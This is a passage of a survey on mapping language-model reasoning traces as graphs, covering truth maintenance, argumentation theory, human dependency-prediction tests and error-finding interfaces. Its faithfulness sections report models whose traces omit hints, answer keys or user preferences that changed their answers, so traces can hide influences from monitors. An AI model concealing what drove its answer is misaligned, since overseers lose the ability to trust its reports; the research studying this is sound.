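Computer scientists dealt with revision and circular support long before language models existed. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, outlined a program that attaches justifications to its beliefs and, when one belief changes, rechecks all those that depend on it. Doyle published a full system in 1979. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified formal account, in which every reason has three parts:

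(inlist, outlist, consequent)

A belief is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if not. The system must accept the consequent when everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out. The outlist makes it possible to hold a belief by default, until something speaks against it. The pens trace might produce these reasons:

| Step | Inlist | Outlist | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
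| 1 | 12 boxes, 6 pens in a box | Step 1 contains a slip | 62 boxed pens |
| 2 | 62 boxed pens, 5 loose pens | | 67 pens in total |
| 3 | 12 boxes, 6 pens in a box | | 72 boxed pens |
| 4 | 72 boxed pens, 5 loose pens | | 77 pens in total |

After step 2, the system accepts 62 and 67. Step 3 adds 72, so the system now accepts two different numbers of boxed pens, 62 and 72. It cannot interpret its nodes, so someone has to mark these two as conflicting. The system then traces the reasons for the conflict back to a belief it held only by default, in this case 62. This search is called dependency-directed backtracking. The system adds a reason to believe that step 1 contains a slip, so it stops accepting 62. It also stops accepting 67, whose only reason depended on 62, and step 4 adds 77. The reasons for 62 and 67 stay on record.

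The result depends on how one encodes the steps. This table treats step 1 as a default and step 3 as certain. If both multiplications were defaults, the system might withdraw the correct one.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Every accepted belief needs a chain of valid reasons that does not pass through the belief itself. In the example with the assumed 6, the 6 and the total are reasons for each other, so the system would accept neither on that basis alone. The model needs a separate default, such as "6 pens in a box, unless the order form gives another number". If the order form lists 8, the default fails and the system stops accepting both the 6 and the total of 77, even though they support each other. If a reliable invoice also gave a total of 77, the system would still accept the total, because it would have an independent reason.

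Withdrawing a premise should not always remove the steps that came after it. In a proof by contradiction, the conclusion holds because the assumption led to a contradiction. *ReasoningFlow* identified 161 patterns of this kind, along with 2,514 in which a model assumed each of several alternatives in turn. Doyle's early system had a special kind of justification for such cases, which requires that one belief follow from others but does not require those others to be true.

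Critics of the approach have said that recording reasons takes too much effort. Doyle replies that the main alternative, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant one should be to give them up, takes at least as much effort if the ranking contains the same information. Recording reasons is harder for reasoning traces, because an annotator has to infer a language model's reasons afterwards, whereas Doyle's program recorded its own as it worked. The method also determines which beliefs a consistent reasoner should give up, but the model may continue to use 67 regardless. Comparing what the model should give up with what it still uses is a good way to find steps that rely on a withdrawn number.

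### Abstract argumentation

When claims attack one another, it may be unclear which to withdraw. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) represents such disputes as a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and its members attack every argument that attacks one of them.

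For the pens, let A be the argument that there are 62 boxed pens and therefore 67 in total, and let B be the argument that there are 72 boxed pens and therefore 77 in total. A and B attack each other, which forms a cycle. Both {A} and {B} are admissible, since each argument can defend itself. They are also the two preferred extensions, which is Dung's term for maximal admissible sets. A more cautious reader can use the grounded extension, which starts from arguments that nothing attacks and adds only those they defend. It is empty here because A and B are both attacked.

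Suppose the model adds argument C, that step 1 forgot to carry the 1. This attacks A, and nothing attacks C. If F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends against all attacks, the grounded extension takes two rounds to build:

F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {B, C}

F({B, C}) = {B, C}

The first round accepts C because it has no attackers. The second adds B because C attacks B's only attacker. The third changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {B, C} and the answer is 77. In Dung's own example, which has the same form, two people each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations, and then one of them makes a further argument that the other cannot answer.

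Dung sums up the principle in an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In ReasoningFlow graphs, the later step is always the attacker, so a standoff like the one between A and B can't appear, and the last claim in any dispute wins. That outcome is usually right, but 16% of the replacement steps in *ReasoningFlow* were incorrect. To represent a real dispute, an annotator would have to let the earlier claim attack the later one as well.

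The theory is less useful for detecting circular support because it does not represent the internal structure of an argument. The argument for the assumed 6 would enter the grounded extension in the first round unless someone added the objection that it was circular. Truth maintenance detects the circularity automatically, but neither approach can use a reason that nobody has recorded.

### Influences that the model does not mention

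Some premises are missing from a trace because they are obvious. In the pens example, the model never writes that all the boxes are full. Other steps are missing because they happen inside the model, such as the Texas step in the Dallas example or the steps for adding 36 and 59. Boppana and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, call reasoning "performative" when the model has already settled on its answer. A graph of this reasoning would describe a derivation that the model no longer needed.

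The most serious omissions are influences that the user would want to know about. To test for them, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it when its answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the prompt moved the answer to the one it suggested. Young measured how often the trace acknowledged the hint in two ways, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and with a keyword search backed by three other models:

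| Source of the hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
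| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Claude judged that the traces failed to acknowledge the hint in about 30% of cases. Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were only weakly related to model size.

The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because the keyword search accepts any mention of an expert's opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. In a graph built from the text, any mention gives the hint a node, but the hint gets an arrow to the answer only if the model says it relied on the hint. Many models mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as their reason. Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance, because Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without.

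The final answers, which users read, omit the hint more often than the traces do. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A graph drawn only from the answer's explanation would therefore miss many influences that appear in the trace.

Agents can pick up such influences from files and messages as well as from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. These signs appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. For answers that matched the user's preference, the main measure was how often the trace included an explicit decision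 to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same wording came from a message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most 7 points.

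An answer can match a preference without being caused by it. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without the cue. The exact rates also depend on the judging model. A second judge gave higher rates throughout but reproduced the main findings. For an agent, a graph built from records, such as LEDGER's, would at least contain the emails, but it might not have an arrow from them to the answer.

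A reasoning trace does not reliably show how much an influence affected a model's choice in an individual case. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared how models discussed an influence, such as the user's stated preference, with how much it affected their choices. The median effect was zero when the models reasoned that they should reject the influence, but the effect was sometimes very strong when they did not mention it.

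### Incomplete or misleading?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested with three small models whether traces that omit a hint are merely incomplete. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it, in every combination of model, task and hint. But many of these traces still affected the answer. For one Llama model and one type of hint, replacing a trace that omitted the hint with three dots changed the answer up to 60% of the time.

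The researchers then generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 traces and a professor's opinion as the hint, the estimate was close to 90% for a small Gemma model and below 50% for the two Llama models. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign that the original traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. Extra traces made almost no difference when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of examples.

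The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 89% of sets of 16 traces would still contain at least one mention. An auditor usually has to judge the single trace that led to the decision, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

The paper's other argument is stronger, and rests on the finding that a hint can influence the answer by changing what the model writes in its trace, without being mentioned there. This is consistent with the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues observed. In such cases, the arrows between the written steps may be accurate even though the hint is missing from the graph.

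### Premises the model never used

An annotator can also make the opposite mistake and add a premise that the model never used. Suppose the model goes straight from 67 to "72 + 5 = 77". A careful reader would complete the argument by adding the missing step, 12 × 6 = 72, but the model might have copied the 72 from a note in the prompt.

Attribution graphs provide real examples of unstated steps that a reader might fill in. A reader would probably assume that a model carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59, and that it recalls a banana's colour when asked whether the banana is yellow, but the researchers found no clear sign of either step. In the Dallas example, however, a reader who supplied "Dallas is in Texas" would have been right.

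The risk is greatest when the annotator's task is to make every step checkable. Liu, Zhang and Lei avoid part of it by drawing the logical graph first and then separately measuring how far the model relies on it. A simpler precaution is to mark every supplied premise as a guess. Some of these guesses are easy to test. If the model multiplied 12 by 6, changing the question to 7 pens in a box should change the 72 to 84. If the 72 stays the same, it probably came from somewhere else. Guesses about background knowledge are harder to test. That knowledge isn't in the prompt, so the researcher has to change the model's internal state, as in the swap of Texas for California.

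### Joint and redundant causes

Two arrows into the same node can mean that the step needs both sources or that either would do. Step 4 needs both the 72 and the 5. If the question also included an invoice with the total, the model could get 77 from either the invoice or the calculation. Most graphs draw both cases the same way, but they respond differently when someone removes a source:

| | Remove one source | Remove the other | Remove both |
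|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Either enough | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |

Scoring sources by removing one at a time gives the wrong result in both cases. When both sources are necessary, each gets full credit, so the total is 200%. When either is enough, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, each scores zero, so the graph has no arrows.

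A hypergraph solves the drawing problem by allowing one arrow to start from several nodes. Liu, Zhang and Lei use a hypergraph with a single joint arrow into each step, so it can show that 77 needs both 72 and 5. But if two separate parts of the trace each established 77, their graph would include only one of them. Doyle's system allows several reasons for the same belief, each with its own list of premises, so it can represent both joint and redundant support.

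These groups are much harder to find by experiment than to draw. For a trace of average length in *Thought Anchors*, resampling every pair of sentences 100 times would take about a million continuations, and there are more than 487,000 groups of three. Macar and colleagues use a stricter measure that requires an idea to stay out of the trace. This accounts for backups that repeat the same idea, but not for a different argument that reaches the same answer. A text-derived graph can narrow the search, since two separate paths to the same claim are an obvious pair to remove together.

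| Graph type | Cycles | Revisions | Unstated steps | Joint and redundant causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | None | Needs a graph for each token | Shows some internal steps | Adds up active causes, omits dormant backups |
| Resampling or attention suppression | None | Shows whether a correction mattered | No nodes for them | Misses backups when testing one step at a time |
| Premise links | None | Omits the link to the corrected step | Only if the annotator adds them | One joint set for each step |
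| ReasoningFlow | None, so circular checks look sound | Attack edges | Mostly missing | Separate arrows |
| LEDGER | None | Keeps failed runs and their fixes | Can include files the agent never mentions | Separate arrows |
| Claims, overwritten | Visible | Lost | Only if the annotator adds them | Separate arrows |
| Claims, with versions | Visible after merging versions | Kept, in a larger graph | Only if the annotator adds them | Separate arrows |
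| Truth maintenance | Rejects circular support | Withdraws what depended on the old claim | Needs recorded reasons | Represents both |
| Abstract argumentation | Handles cycles of attack only | Treats them as attacks | Needs recorded arguments | Hidden inside each argument |

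## Can readers tell which steps a model relied on?

Anyone who draws a graph by reading a trace has to judge which earlier sentences each new one came from. In August 2025, Levy and colleagues published a test of how well people can do this. They deleted sentences from real traces to see which later sentences changed, then asked 80 people to predict the results. The participants did barely better than chance.

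### How the test worked

The traces came from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 word problems from GSM8K. Both models solved every problem. To find out whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, Levy and colleagues used the deletion test from the first section, in which they delete the earlier sentence and have the model write the target again. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. Another language model then scored how similar the new sentence was to the original in meaning and in its role in the solution. A score of 2 or less out of 10 meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more meant that it did not. The researchers discarded pairs with scores in between, and found no mistakes when they checked 200 of the judgements by hand.

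Each question in the test contained a word problem and the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four had changed the target when deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they could read the beginning of what the model wrote after the deletion.

Levy and colleagues recruited the participants online. All had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Everyone answered the same 50 questions, and the top half earned a bonus.

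### Near-chance scores, but not guesses

Participants scored 29% on average, or between 14 and 15 correct answers, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, more education, frequent use of AI and familiarity with reasoning traces made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not help.

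However, at least half of the readers chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, which would almost never happen if they were simply guessing. That answer was right on only 10 of the 25 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, and the revised version of 28 August 2025 still contains both figures. No whole number of questions out of 25 comes to 42%, so 40% is probably correct. Random answers would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so even the popular choices did not clearly beat chance.

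Participants scored 37.8% on questions from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on questions from Qwen3. Levy and colleagues report this gap as statistically significant, but their analysis allows for differences between participants and not between questions. The overall average implies about 24 questions from DeepSeek-R1 and 26 from Qwen3. With so few, a handful of unusually hard or easy questions could account for much of the gap. Even so, the Qwen3 score is below 25%, so participants seem to have been drawn to sentences that made no difference when deleted.

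### The sprint question

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These sentences come before it:

| Sentence | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | Restates the problem, including the 60 metres | B |
| 3 | The model needs the weekly total | |
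| 4 | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" | C |
| 5 | The model will start with the components | D |
| 6 | James does 3 sprints a session, 3 times a week | |

The correct answer is C, although option B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. When the researchers deleted sentence 4, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting sentence 2 did not change the target, presumably because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem.

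Sentence 4 therefore influenced what the model did next, but the number cannot have come from it. Someone who chose B may have been right about the source of the 60 metres and still been marked wrong. As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, deleting one source at a time fails to identify a source when another can take its place.

### Do people misread the model, or does deletion measure wording?

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language by very different rules than people do. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, arguing that a trace is a kind of working memory that the model writes for its own later use, and that it need not mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader.

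Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before it. A variant could add 10 to every number before storing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract the 10 whenever it needs one. It would still calculate the numbers correctly, but anyone who took the stored numbers at face value would misunderstand it. The example shows that such a code is possible, but not that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 used one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching experiments suggest that models don't, at least for simple puzzles. When they changed the name a model had reached at one step, the larger model usually gave the answer that followed from the new name.

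The other explanation is that deleting a sentence often measures how sensitive the model is to wording, and not whether it relies on what the sentence says. The example questions in the paper's appendix contain a good deal of evidence for this:

| Problem | Target sentence | Most popular choice | Correct choice | What the model wrote after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance class | 16 divided by 4 is 4 | Plan to calculate 25% of 16 | The same | Began the same calculation with 0.25 |
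| Vacuum cleaners | Introduces a variable for the starting number | Summary of the sales | The same | Summarised the sales |
| Download | Asks whether Carla loses her progress | Carla has to start again after a restart | Plan to split the problem into parts | Announced that it would break the problem down |
| Glasses | Asks whether the total is right | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see" | Began to state the total cost |
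| Sheep | Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep | Looked for Charleston's number in order to find Toulouse's |

In the download and vacuum-cleaner problems, the model wrote much the same sentence again after the deletion. It may then have written the original target one sentence late. The method counts this as a dependency even if only the order changed. Macar and colleagues' work on deleted ideas that return suggests this is common.

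The dance-class question has a similar problem. After the deletion, the model began to calculate the same quantity in decimals, which would presumably also have given 4. One of the wrong options was the sentence that first worked out the 16. The target depends on that result, but two later sentences repeat it, so deleting the original sentence changed nothing.

In the glasses problem, the model stopped to question its total 17 sentences after opening the trace with "Okay, let's see". Without that opening sentence, it did not question the total. An auditor would want to know about this effect if the check had caught a mistake, but nobody could work it out from the meaning of the words.

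The sheep problem fits Levy and colleagues' own interpretation better. The target multiplies 4 by 20, and each of the two options in the table supplies one of those numbers. Both facts also appear elsewhere in the text, but only deleting the 20 changed the target. A reader can't tell which copy of a fact the model will use.

Always choosing the most probable token also turns a gradual effect into a yes-or-no result. Suppose the model would start the target sentence with "Each" with a probability of 41% and with "So" with a probability of 40%. A deletion that lowers the first figure by one point and raises the second by one point produces a different sentence and counts as a dependency. In another case, a deletion might cut the probability of "Each" from 95% to 55% and count as having no effect, because "Each" remains the most probable token. Resampling many continuations, as in *Thought Anchors*,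 would reveal the size of both changes.

The test is good evidence that people cannot predict which deletions will change a model's next sentence, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand where its content came from.

### Other measures of importance

Readers of traces also do badly on measures that are less sensitive to wording, though in most of these studies the reader was a language model. Du and colleagues measured how much each step changes the probability of the final answer, and asked models of several sizes to rate the steps from the text. Larger models did better, but on the main test set even the best scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

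Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rank the steps of correct traces by importance. They then removed steps one by one, starting with the least important, and kept each removal only if the model still reached the right answer. This left 31–43% of the steps up to the point where the model had enough to answer. Removing steps in random order left 22–33%, fewer than Gemini's ranking did for all five models on both sets of problems. The random procedure may have benefited from trying every step individually, but Gemini's reading of the text was clearly a poor guide to which steps the model could do without.

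In an earlier study, *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings with a different measure. They argued that a model can often reconstruct a deleted sentence from what it learned in training, so they adjusted the model's weights to make it forget the content of one step. They then had it answer again without writing a trace and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. In a sample of 100 cases, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the step supported the answer. The correlation between these ratings and the fall in probability was only 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

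This result is also ambiguous, because Tutek and colleagues asked people whether a step logically supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. The ratings could be reasonable even if the model reached its answer by another route. The study covered small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, and forgetting a fact may affect a model differently from forgetting an intermediate result in arithmetic.

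### Graphs drawn by hand

Most people drawing a graph of the pens example would draw an arrow from step 3 (12 × 6 = 72) to step 4 (72 + 5 = 77). One of the two explanations of the deletion test is that people generally misread how models use text. If so, this arrow is only a guess about the model, and an auditor would need an experiment to confirm it. More careful annotators would not solve the problem, since neither education nor extra time improved scores in the test.

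If deletion mostly measures wording, the arrow may well be correct and the deletion test wrong. As in the first section, the model might write step 4 even without step 3, while deleting a remark such as "let me see" could change step 4 without affecting the total. A hand-drawn graph would then be a reasonable map of the argument, while one built from deletions would show what steers the model from one sentence to the next. This could explain part of the mismatch that *ReasoningFlow* found between links read from the text and links measured by blocking attention.

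Under either explanation, agreement between annotators is not evidence that the model used the links they drew. The *ReasoningFlow* annotators agreed closely with one another, but participants in this test also agreed closely on 15 questions where the popular answer was wrong.

Researchers could also test readers better by changing a number, as suggested earlier for the stock file and the invoice. For example, they could replace the 72 in step 3 with 84 and ask readers what the model will then write in step 4. If readers predict 89 and the model writes 89, they have understood where the number in step 4 came from.

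### Beyond short traces and single links

The participants considered only the first 20 or so sentences of traces about easy problems, where models mostly restate the question and plan. Levy and colleagues expect similar results in other domains, but calculations and corrections make up more of a long trace, and people may find those easier to follow. The researchers also spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions, so choosing the nearest sentence every time could not help. Doing so may work better on ordinary traces, since most of the strong links in the court cases studied by JeaniceK and colleagues were between neighbouring sentences.

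The test is available online, but no one appears to have published a direct replication, with the same models or others. Repeating it with new questions would be especially useful for checking the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Levy and colleagues also did not ask anyone to find an error, which is a different skill. A person who doesn't know what made the model write "wait" in the pens trace can still see that 12 × 6 is not 62. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested error detection with six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts. However, plain chain-of-thought traces were better for checking the answer, and the preferred formats led to more false alarms on correct reasoning.

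## Finding errors with interactive graphs: iGraph and ReasonDiag

iGraph is an interface that turns a model's solution to a word problem into a graph, which the reader can go through one step at a time. In an experiment with 125 students, people found more errors with it than with plain text, but they also did so with two interactive formats that contained no graph. ReasonDiag, a later system, displays much longer reasoning traces, where readers need more help, but its developers did not compare it with plain text.

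### The iGraph experiment

The iGraph researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 500 solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K, each four to seven steps long. In 450 of them, the model inserted one of nine kinds of error, such as a wrong calculation, a value misread from the question, a missing step or an invented fact. The other 50 solutions were correct.

The researchers presented the solutions in four formats:

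- Plain text is an ordinary written solution.
- Interactive text divides the same solution into blocks, which the reader reveals one by one.
- Interactive code turns each step into a line of simple code and lists the current value of every variable.
- The graph, iGraph, lays the steps out from left to right as nodes joined by arrows, with an explanation underneath.

All three interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarise the problem's key numbers and give each quantity the same colour wherever it appears. In a graph of the pens example, "12 boxes" might be blue in the question, in the summary and in the node that multiplies 12 by 6.

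Each student used one format to judge ten solutions, nine of which were wrong. They had to say whether each solution was correct (verification) and, if they thought it was wrong, name the faulty step (error localisation).

| Format | Verification accuracy | Error localisation | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
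| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, and the researchers report that these differences were statistically significant. A randomly chosen graph user would have a better verification score than a randomly chosen plain-text user about three times in four, counting ties as half. Graph users were also slightly faster on average, but no two formats differed significantly in time. Individual times varied by about 40 seconds around each average, so a difference of seven seconds could easily be due to chance.

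### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A student who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90% on verification, more than the average score in any format. A format could therefore have raised scores just by making people more suspicious, without helping them understand the solutions.

On average, graph users made 1.44 wrong judgements out of ten, and plain-text users made 2.65. Each student saw only one correct solution, so at most one of each student's mistakes can have been a false alarm. Plain-text users therefore accepted at least 1.65 wrong solutions on average, while graph users accepted at most 1.44. Graph users did miss fewer errors, but this could still be because they were more suspicious.

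Error localisation is the stronger measure because a student can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. In a solution with four to seven steps, a random guess would be right 14–25% of the time. The graph's advantage over plain text was also larger on this measure, at 19.1 percentage points compared with 12.1. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all nine wrong solutions or only to those that the student rejected. If they refer to all nine, plain-text users found the faulty step in about 5.9 solutions and graph users in about 7.7.

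The experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. Each student judged only one correct solution, which gives about 31 such judgements per format. With so few, a measured false-alarm rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This matters because Lim and colleagues found that structured formats led people to reject more correct reasoning.

As with CRV, false alarms matter much more when errors are rare. Suppose a reader rejects 85% of wrong solutions and 15% of correct ones. In the experiment, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so 98% of the solutions this reader rejected would be wrong. If only one solution in 20 were wrong, that figure would fall to 23%. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and explain that covering all nine kinds of error with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions would have required 18 questions per student,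 which they worried would cause fatigue. They could instead have given each student fewer kinds of error.

### How much of the gain comes from the graph

Interactive text is a fairer comparison for the graph than plain text, because it has the colours, summary and side-by-side layout that plain text lacks, but no graph or arrows. It beat plain text by 13.2 points on localisation and 7.1 points on verification, compared with 19.1 and 12.1 points for the graph.

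The remaining differences, 5.9 and 5.0 points, are the best available estimates of what the graph itself added. The researchers found no significant difference in verification between the three interactive formats, and for localisation they report only comparisons with plain text. A five-point gap could still be real, since groups of about 31 people are too small to measure it reliably. But the experiment does not establish that drawing arrows between steps helps people find errors, and the page layout may explain most of the improvement over plain text.

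If the arrows did help, they probably helped more with some kinds of error than others. In the pens example, a reader can see from that step alone that 12 × 6 is not 62. An arrow is more useful if the model multiplies the wrong two numbers, because it shows where they came from. The researchers compared the formats separately for each kind of error and found no significant differences in verification. But each student saw only one example of each kind, so these comparisons could have detected only large effects.

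The solutions were also unusually easy to draw as graphs. Claude marked the facts, steps, calculations and variables in each one, and the software built all four formats from these labels. Someone who draws a graph of an existing trace has to infer its dependencies, and the annotating models in *ReasoningFlow* made many mistakes at this. A wrong arrow might lead a reader away from the error. The students could also probably have checked a solution by solving the problem themselves, but an auditor often has to judge reasoning about a problem that is too hard or too long to redo.

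Some of the paper's statistics cannot be right. It gives the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verification, localisation and time, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. It gives a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8 for one localisation comparison, but U is always a multiple of one half. It also reports 300 solutions in each format, while its total of 2,000 pages implies 500. The averages in the table may still be correct, but anyone relying on the significance tests should recalculate them from the original data.

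### ReasonDiag's error detector

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) present ReasonDiag, a tool for checking reasoning traces of dozens to over a hundred steps. They first asked nine experienced users of reasoning models about checking traces. The users complained that traces were long and repetitive, and several could not trace a conclusion back to its premises when the model kept revising its work. ReasonDiag therefore looks for errors automatically and displays the results for a person to check.

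The detector uses GPT-5, an OpenAI model, together with two outside tools. It works in four stages:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and labels each one by its function, using the categories from *Thought Anchors*. It sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
2. It links each remaining step to its premises with the PARC method, producing what Chen and colleagues call a premise tree.
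3. For claims about the world, a fact-checking tool called Loki searches the web for evidence. If the sources contradict the claim, disagree with one another or don't exist, the detector flags the step.
4. For inferences, GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formulas. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks them.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 and then sets up the calculation 2025 − 1992. The launch was actually in 1990, so the fact check should flag the date. The subtraction follows correctly from that date, so it should pass the logic check, although its result will be two years too low.

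The errors that the logic check can catch depend on the query the program sends to Z3. If the query tests whether the premises and the conclusion can all be true together, the check will detect a contradiction such as 12 × 6 = 62. But it will accept an unsupported claim that contradicts nothing, such as "there are 12 boxes, so the pens are blue". To test whether a conclusion follows, the program has to check whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. The paper's description fits the first query better, but Chen and colleagues say the check also flags small leaps and unstated assumptions, which would require the second.

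### Following an error through the display

ReasonDiag has three linked views. The overview arranges the steps along a horizontal line. Red arcs above the line connect each wrong step to the later steps it affects, and grey arcs below connect expressions of doubt to the earlier steps they question. The second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries and draws the links between premises and conclusions. The third shows the original text.

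A step in the section view can be green with a red outline, meaning it seems correct in itself but depends on an error. In the pens example, step 1 would be red because of the 62, and step 2 would be green with a red outline. Step 3 might have a grey arc back to step 1. Neither step 4 nor the answer would have a red outline, so the reader could tell without rereading the arithmetic that the mistake did not affect the answer.

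One participant, an undergraduate in mathematical science who knew little about AI, used the display on a 97-step trace about the digits in a calculation. She filtered the steps to find the final answer and saw that it was outlined in red. She then clicked it and followed the red path back to the step where the error began. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but had not lowered the thousands digit.

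The same slip is easier to see in 5,200 − 1,700. Borrowing from the thousands gives 12 − 7 = 5 in the hundreds and lowers the 5 in the thousands to 4, so the answer is 3,500. Someone who forgets to lower the 5 gets 4,500, even though each subtraction is correct.

The student also noticed wrong steps followed by expressions of doubt, with no long red arcs leading onward. The borrowing mistake had produced impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and each time the model had gone back to adjust earlier digits. In plain text, these repairs would have been spread over many similar-looking lines. The display made it easier to distinguish the errors the model had dealt with from the one that reached the answer.

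In another case, a doctoral student examined a trace about a baseball player's 1977 statistics. The model had recalled some figures with the words "but I'm not sure", and later steps repeated them as established facts without new evidence. The later steps did not show how weak their source was, but the premise links led straight back to it.

### What the flags cost the person checking them

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which a group of ten annotators had labelled for errors. They compared it with GPT-5 answering a yes-or-no question about each sentence. ReasonDiag had a recall of 0.801 (the share of real errors flagged) and a precision of 0.306 (the share of flags that were right), while GPT-5 alone had a recall of 0.658 and a precision of 0.432. These are averages over the 13 traces, but they give a rough idea of the work involved in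 checking traces that contain 100 errors:

| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 80 | 66 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 34 |
| False alarms | 182 | 86 |
| Total flags to check | 262 | 152 |

A reader using ReasonDiag would find 14 more errors but have to check 110 more flags, or about eight per additional error. Chen and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a false alarm takes one check to rule out, whereas a missed error may force the reader to search the whole trace. That is reasonable if the flags cover only a small part of the trace.

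In one trace with 150 checkable steps, the detector flagged two unbroken runs of 18 and 98 steps, and only 8% of the flags were correct. The shorter run began with a true statement, that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference between two triangular numbers. (For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6.) The fact-checking tool had found a similar but different claim and treated it as a refutation. The detector then also flagged the steps that depended on the true statement.

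Such chain reactions caused 44.48% of all false alarms. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models tend to list more premises than a step needs, and in ReasonDiag an unnecessary link could spread a false alarm to more steps. But the display also makes these false alarms easier to handle, because a reader who sees a long run of red can go back to the step where it started, find that the step is correct and dismiss the flags that came from it. If that removed all such false alarms in the table, about 101 would remain, or 1.3 for each real error. GPT-5 alone has about the same ratio but finds fewer errors.

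This is the best argument for combining the detector with a graph, though it assumes readers can clear a whole run of flags correctly. A run may also contain a real error, which a reader who dismisses all the flags together will miss. Chen and colleagues did not measure how long readers took to clear a run or how often they made this mistake.

ReasonDiag's higher recall is also less certain than the averages suggest. It had higher recall than GPT-5 alone in seven of the 13 traces, the same in three and lower in three. Precision varied even more between traces, from 0.05 to 0.79. In a sample this small, a few unusual traces can change the average considerably.

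### Sixteen interviews

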